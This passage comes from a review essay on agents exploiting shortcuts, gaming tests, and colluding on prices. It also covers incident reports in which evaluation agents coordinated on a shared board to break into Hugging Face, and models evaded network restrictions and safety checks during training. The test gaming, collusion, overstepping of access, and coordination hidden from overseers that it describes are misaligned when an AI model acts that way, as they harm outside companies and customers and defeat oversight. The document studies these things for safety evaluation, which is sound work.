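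Grok-4 Fast cheated least, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to its giving up early, typically after four or five turns on a difficult task. None of its 1,576 commands touched the test files, so it never learned how to game them. Its low cheating score is therefore little evidence of whether it would have done so. Opus 4.6 is a better candidate for an agent that declines to cheat, because it kept working and still had a low score. But it also completed most tasks honestly, so it had less reason to look for a shortcut.

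Models tend to exploit shortcuts more often when tasks are harder. Thaman made each task harder by adding data, distractions and tighter limits, while keeping the available shortcuts the same. The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
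| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase for Sonnet 4.5 could be chance, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks. Thaman attributes this to shortcuts becoming more attractive as honest work gets harder. Exploration could also contribute. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks, up from 12 on the standard ones, so an agent had more opportunities to come across a shortcut.

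Agents exploit shortcuts far more often when the shortcut is in plain view. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three data-analysis tasks. In each, an agent could exploit a flaw in the data to raise its score on a public test, but the gain disappeared on hidden data. Agents submitted solutions that exploited the flaw in 57.1% of runs. An explicit warning against invalid methods lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while the rates of most other agents changed little.

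Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest exploit rate in this experiment, at 76.1%, despite its low score on the server tasks. One likely reason is that an agent can mistake a statistical flaw for a useful pattern, whereas tampering with a test is plainly cheating. An agent's exploit rate on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of its rate on another.

When one shortcut is blocked, agents can turn to others. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), agents had to repair software bugs that already had correct, published fixes. With internet access, they exploited the published fix in up to 74.6% of a model's runs. Without it, they turned to the local copy of the project's history (up to 60.9% of runs) or tried to recall the fix from memory (up to 57.2%). A prompt emphasizing principled conduct cut attempts to single digits. Thaman had more success combining several protections, including restricted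 file access and stricter checks, which lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without a clear loss in task success.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Companies that use agents to set prices could harm their customers if the agents stop competing. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues had three agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, the agents set their prices at the same time and could send one another a short message. The lowest price won the sale, so competition should have pushed prices close to 10.

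No prompt mentioned coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or the sale price stayed at 15 or higher. By this definition, the sellers colluded in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient personality. With so few runs, a difference as large as none versus three would arise by chance about one time in six, so the experiment shows that collusion can happen but doesn't reliably show which prompt makes it more likely.

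*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows more clearly when high prices last. It compares prices with the competitive level, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. Two patient agents, which put a high value on future profits, settled about 22% above this level. Three reached 36%, though more slowly, while four reached 11% and five only 3%. When language-model agents competed with a pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds.

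Prices could stay high without agents having discovered a collusive strategy if several sellers explore too little to try lower prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews evidence from Fish and colleagues that supports both weak exploration and strategic behavior as explanations. Their agents' prices changed slowly from round to round, which fits weak exploration. But when the researchers inserted concerns about a price war into an agent's reasoning and reran the experiment from that point, prices rose significantly. At least some of the high prices therefore came from agents avoiding a price war.

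### Separating finding from willingness

An agent with an exploit rate of zero may never have found the exploit, or may have found it and not used it. In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (2026), Mouzouni ran about 10,000 trials in which a hidden file let the agent pass a programming test without solving the problem. Every prompt told the agent to respect all rules, and one other sentence varied. When that sentence told Claude Sonnet 4 to list every file on the system, it came across the hidden file but did not use it in any of 50 trials. When the sentence described the task as a puzzle, the exploit rate was 38% to 40%.

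Mouzouni concludes that Claude's use of the file depended on how it understood the task, not on its ability to find the file. GPT-4.1 didn't exploit the file in any of its 1,850 trials, but it never looked outside the task folder, so this result is almost no evidence of what it would have done with the file if it had found it.

In the puzzle, a trial counted as exploitation if any of the agent's commands mentioned the hidden file or similar terms, so an agent that only looked inside the file could have counted. Part of the jump to 40% may therefore come from agents exploring more.

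Phone-use agents can appear safe when they are simply incapable. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 700 moments at which an agent's next action could be safe or unsafe, such as a screen asking it to approve a payment, and counted safe choices, unsafe choices, and failures to do anything relevant.

| Model | Safe choice | Unsafe choice | No relevant action |
|---|---|---|---|
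| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |

When AutoGLM did something relevant, it chose safely only two thirds of the time, compared with 86% for Gemini. Its overall rate of harmless actions, 90.5%, was still slightly higher than Gemini's. If AutoGLM became more capable without improving its choices, it would cause more harm.

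Counting attempts separately from successes also helps. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, some models tried to exploit the local project history in more than half of their runs, but no agent succeeded this way. A count of successes alone would not have shown that these agents were willing to cheat but were looking in the wrong place.

The agents' written reasoning is weaker evidence of willingness. Prasad and colleagues found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of their runs that both judges had marked as cheating. To estimate how often an aware agent cheats, the researchers would also need to count the runs in which an agent noticed the shortcut but did not use it. The cheating rate can depend heavily on which runs are counted. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 20.8% of all its runs, but in 46.8% of those in which it recorded at least one experiment.

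*Instrumental Choices* (2026), by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, comes closest to separating the two causes. Ten models worked on seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut such as spending another team's credits or tampering with a shutdown control. The researchers varied whether the shortcut was forbidden, whether it was useful, and whether the official procedure worked.

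Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, far more than telling the model the task was critical. But a blocked procedure gives an agent both a stronger motive to use the shortcut and a reason to search for one, so the increase doesn't show which mattered.

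A fuller test would vary permission and visibility independently, while keeping the task the same:

| | Agent must find the route | Agent is shown the route |
|---|---|---|
| Route forbidden | Finding and willingness together | Willingness |
| Route permitted | Finding | Ability to carry it out |

Suppose agents use the route in 2% of runs when it is hidden and forbidden (the ordinary test), 10% when it is shown and forbidden, 20% when it is hidden and permitted, and 100% when it is shown and permitted. They find the route about 20% of the time and are willing to break the rule about 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 2%, which matches the ordinary test. If it didn't match, finding and willingness would be affecting each other. For example, agents might search less thoroughly for a route they aren't allowed to use.

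Researchers have to show the route neutrally, because a pointed hint could look like permission or reveal that the agent is in a test. They could put the information in a document that every agent has to read. In the hidden condition, they should also record whether each agent encountered the route, though opening a file doesn't prove that an agent understood what it offered. Repeating the test with a better harness would then show how much the exploit rate rises when exploration improves.

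### What a test that finds nothing shows

If an agent takes no harmful route in n independent runs, the rate at which it takes one under the same conditions is probably below about 3/n. For 300 runs, that limit is 1%. The agent's willingness to use the route is also below about 1% if it encountered the route in every run. But if it encountered the route in only 2% of runs, it could be willing to use it half the time and still produce the same result.

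Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a person's mind. Suppose the choice is between a higher harm rate and one half as large. After 520 clean trials, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the higher rate is 1%, but by only 1.3 if it is 0.1%. To shift the odds by a factor of two, a test needs about

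n = 0.69 / (0.5 × higher harm rate)

clean trials. That comes to 138 trials for a harm rate of 1% and about 139,000 for a rate of one in 100,000. Repeating each prompt only a few times can also hide failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that with three or fewer tries, a prompt that fails occasionally looks the same as one that never fails. A prompt that produces harm 10% of the time would pass three tries in a row 73% of the time.

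Kaur also shows that the value of a clean result depends on how likely the test was to expose an unsafe model. Suppose a model is willing to use a harmful route but finds it in only 0.1% of runs with a basic harness. It would pass a 100-run test about 90% of the time. With a harness that raised the chance of finding the route to 5%, it would pass less than 1% of the time. A clean result in a basic harness is therefore poor evidence about how the same model would behave in a better one.

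The harness matters less when the way to cheat is easy to see. Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a different harness and found no significant change in how often they cheated on the data tasks. The task mattered much more. In pilot experiments on an open-ended research task, five agents showed no clear cheating, even under added pressure. Prasad and colleagues suggest that this task's stricter instructions discouraged cheating and that the agents had many legitimate ways to keep improving the score.

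A model may also hold back exploration on purpose, a possibility that Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) examine in *Exploration Hacking*.

A clean result is most useful when the tested agent has the same harness, tools, prompts and time limits as the released one, and even then it applies only to the kinds of task tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety testing, recommends reporting the number of independent runs, the rule for counting an exploit, the agent's opportunities to inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behavior continues after the loophole is closed. Reporting the share of runs in which the agent encountered the harmful route would also help readers distinguish an agent that declined the route from one that never found it.

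## Reports from agents at scale

The tests described so far start with a known route and count how often agents take it. Reports from developers and outside evaluators begin when someone notices a surprising result, and investigators then reconstruct how the agents reached it. Such a report can prove that a discovery happened outside a controlled experiment. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents fail to make one, because hardly anyone investigates runs in which nothing surprising happened.

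### How the cases came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on July 16, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, a July 19 alert about its internal systems led OpenAI to investigate, and it established the link the next day by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

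OpenAI had earlier signs. A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 4, agents sent so much traffic to a shared service that it stopped working. Agents that caused no outage and harmed no outside company might well have gone unnoticed, so the published cases probably overrepresent discoveries with visible effects.

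Companies also find more cases when they look for them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Anthropic's assessment of its cases, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, involving six runs, but missed a fourth because the search had overlooked some of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

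Six runs in 141,000 is about 4 in 100,000, but an agent with a real opportunity might misbehave far more often. Anthropic chose these transcripts because internet access seemed possible, and many of the agents may not have had it. The 481 million transcripts include many tests unrelated to security, so they are even less suitable for estimating a rate. Detection can also fail. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the incident that most worried the company, because they classified the model's surroundings as simulated based on that reasoning.

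### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof.

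Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on these tasks searched their surroundings for another way to score. On July 8, one of them worked out that it could leave messages in a service that all the agents used to install software, and it asked for help there. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By July 13, about 1,200 had used this message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

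This pattern weakens the case for treating poor exploration as a safeguard. An agent that settles for the first acceptable option stops searching once it finds one, but on an impossible task no honest option is acceptable, so this habit gives little protection. OpenAI also found that agents could be more likely to use the board when their tasks were harder and when they had more tokens for reasoning. This doesn't prove that extra reasoning made the agents better explorers, because longer runs give an agent more chances to come across the board.

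The agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret code for any task. But they had concluded from a paper about the evaluation that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. METR believes OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so any agent could have earned full marks by submitting the code it already had.

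The agents' reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It had run the evaluation without the safeguards it uses in its products. In later tests, the harness and instructions from those products reduced models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. The instructions may have made the models less willing to attack or stopped them from searching for a way to do it.

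### What the group found and what it missed

METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example concerns the scorer. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can never see what happens next. In a group, though, an agent that is about to finish can arrange for information to reach the others afterwards. Several agents did this, even though it put their own scores at some risk and they had nothing to gain. The agent that proposed the idea eventually judged the risk too high and removed its own version.

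In the theoretical work of Banihashem and colleagues, a series of agents can stop exploring too early because each cares only about its own results. Some agents on the message board instead ran experiments that could ruin their own task but inform the others. A few persuaded agents with little budget left to volunteer. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and divided the work among several approaches to avoid duplication.

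The shared board could also narrow the search. Until July 11, agents on the board were pursuing several approaches at once. After one agent posted a first way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of these agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%, yet the attack revealed little about the scorer. The mistaken belief about the scorer also spread through the board. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the generated codes, which steered them away from the simplest route to a full score. A less cautious agent working alone might have just submitted its code.

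METR could not determine how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. A fair comparison would give separate agents the same total budget as a coordinated group. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites an Anthropic experiment of this kind, in which coordinated groups found about as many software flaws as single agents did with the same number of tokens. Much of a group's advantage may therefore come from its size. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where speed counts and one agent can build on what another finds.

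The agents that used the board were not a typical sample. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. METR's transcripts come from agents that reached it, so they can't show how many of the others searched without success and how many never searched.

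Agents made some discoveries more than once. They had set up a less popular message board about five hours before the main one, and two agents separately gained the same unauthorized access on July 9. If the runs had been independent, these repeats would suggest that the discoveries were not especially rare. But about 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while agents were already using a message board, so they may have been repeating behavior that training had reinforced.

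### Unintended routes during training

OpenAI traced the message boards to May 2026. On May 8, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. While trying to get around this, it accidentally left a file in the shared service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

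Training also rewarded some of the agents' workarounds. In one case, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment widely, discovered that it had more control over the computer than intended, used this to change the time, and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

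A broken task is especially likely to reinforce an unintended route, because no honest attempt earns a competing reward. In the group-based training method that Ye and colleagues used, the only successful attempt in a group of n gets an adjustment of

√(n − 1)

This is about 2.6 for a group of 8 and 7.9 for a group of 64. If half the attempts had succeeded, the adjustment for each success would have been only 1. A larger group is also more likely to contain a rare success. If each attempt finds the route with a small probability p, and training averages the adjustments within a group, the expected push towards the route is roughly p × √(n − 1) per task, which triples when the group grows from 8 to 64 attempts.

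Larger groups also sped up reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming during training, in experiments. *SimHack* (2026) tracked reward hacking across 325 training runs on coding problems. Hacking began sooner with more attempts per problem and when the problems went from easy to hard. A model's initial tendency to hack did not alone determine when hacking began, because training settings and chance also mattered. Changes such as reordering the problems delayed the onset by 96.6%.

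Whether a rare exploit becomes common also depends on the model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit the scoring through reinforcement learning alone. After an earlier round of training primed the models, two whose exploit rates started near zero learned the exploit within 100 steps and reached peak rates of 80% to 90%. Llama3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero even after priming.

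A failed exploit can also lead to a better one. The models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) could rewrite the tests that scored their programs. At first, they wrote new tests that their own programs still failed, so they went back to honest attempts. When those also earned no reward, they rewrote the tests so that any program would pass, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. Someone who checked during the honest phase could easily have concluded that the models had stopped tampering with the tests.

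Laboratories report some rates for their own models in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training, an older model summarized them, and researchers reviewed the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes a figure from internal use.

| Model and setting | Behavior | Rate |
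|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, training | Tried to get around network restrictions | About 0.05% of episodes |
| Mythos Preview, training | Succeeded in doing so | About 0.01% of episodes |
| Mythos Preview, training | Gained more access to its environment after being blocked | About 0.2% of episodes |
| Mythos Preview, internal use | Tried to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions |
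| Mythos 5.1, internal use | Worked around safety checks or started other agents without them | Under 0.01% of completions |

At a success rate of 0.01%, a million training episodes would contain about 100 successes for training to reinforce. The rate is probably higher on tasks where the honest route is blocked, because the average includes many episodes in which the model had no reason to look for a workaround. The figures for training and internal use are also hard to compare, because an episode is a whole attempt at a task, while a completion is usually a single output, and one attempt can contain hundreds of completions.

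Training also produced extreme cases of weak exploration. In at least a few episodes, Mythos Preview retried a failed action hundreds of times despite growing evidence that it couldn't work. Short tests can easily miss rare behavior. Anthropic tested an early version of the model for 24 hours before allowing wider internal use, but the most worrying behavior appeared only during that wider use.

### Rerunning an incident

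In each of Anthropic's four incidents, agents worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. A lone agent can therefore do serious harm, although these agents didn't have to find a way out of their test environment first.

Anthropic reran three of the incidents from various points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. In one of them, an internal research model had originally stopped its attack once it realized that its surroundings were real. It continued in most of the reruns, so the original transcript had made the model look more careful than it usually was.

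Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Making this evidence clearer barely changed its behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better exploration would probably not have helped, because the problem was how the model used what it had already found.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of this incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The simulation provides rates that the original incidents can't, but only for a situation that Anthropic already knew could go wrong. It doesn't show how often agents reach such situations.

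### The search for a weakness in HAWK

Long searches by agents can also serve a legitimate purpose. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery put no existing system at risk.

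People had already narrowed the search considerably. Earlier mathematical work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible, but it left open whether HAWK had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos still had to find one and turn it into a working attack. The Anthropic researcher who worked with Mythos was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking them.

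The harness may have mattered more. It ran several agents that could exchange messages, search published papers and test ideas with mathematical software. Two agents investigated the key idea. The first rejected it, but the second found a way to make it work, and the two eventually agreed. The second agent clearly corrected a premature rejection, though a single agent might also have returned to the idea later.

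Human persistence played a larger part in a second project, an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Mythos at first reported that existing attacks could not be improved. A researcher replied that models tend to assume this and need encouragement, and Mythos then rewrote its harness to search for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher intervened three more times, once when Mythos was looking for simple attacks, once when it leaned toward switching targets, and finally to encourage it to aim for harder results. None of these messages contained a mathematical idea. Mythos found the main idea three days later.

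Anthropic describes the AES discovery as almost entirely autonomous. That is fair for the mathematics, but the researcher repeatedly made the decision to keep exploring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no such encouragement. However, they mostly ran on a model that METR calls highly persistent and had a different kind of task, so the contrast doesn't show that agents search harder for harmful routes than for useful ones.

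Anthropic published the strongest attacks it had found. Its work on several other encryption methods produced both large and small improvements, but a list of successes can't show how many searches failed. It also can't show how much of the success came from skill at exploring and how much from mathematical knowledge, a large budget or the ability to check an answer. Repeating the HAWK search many times at the same cost, with one agent in some runs and several in others, would give a success rate and show how much using several agents helped.
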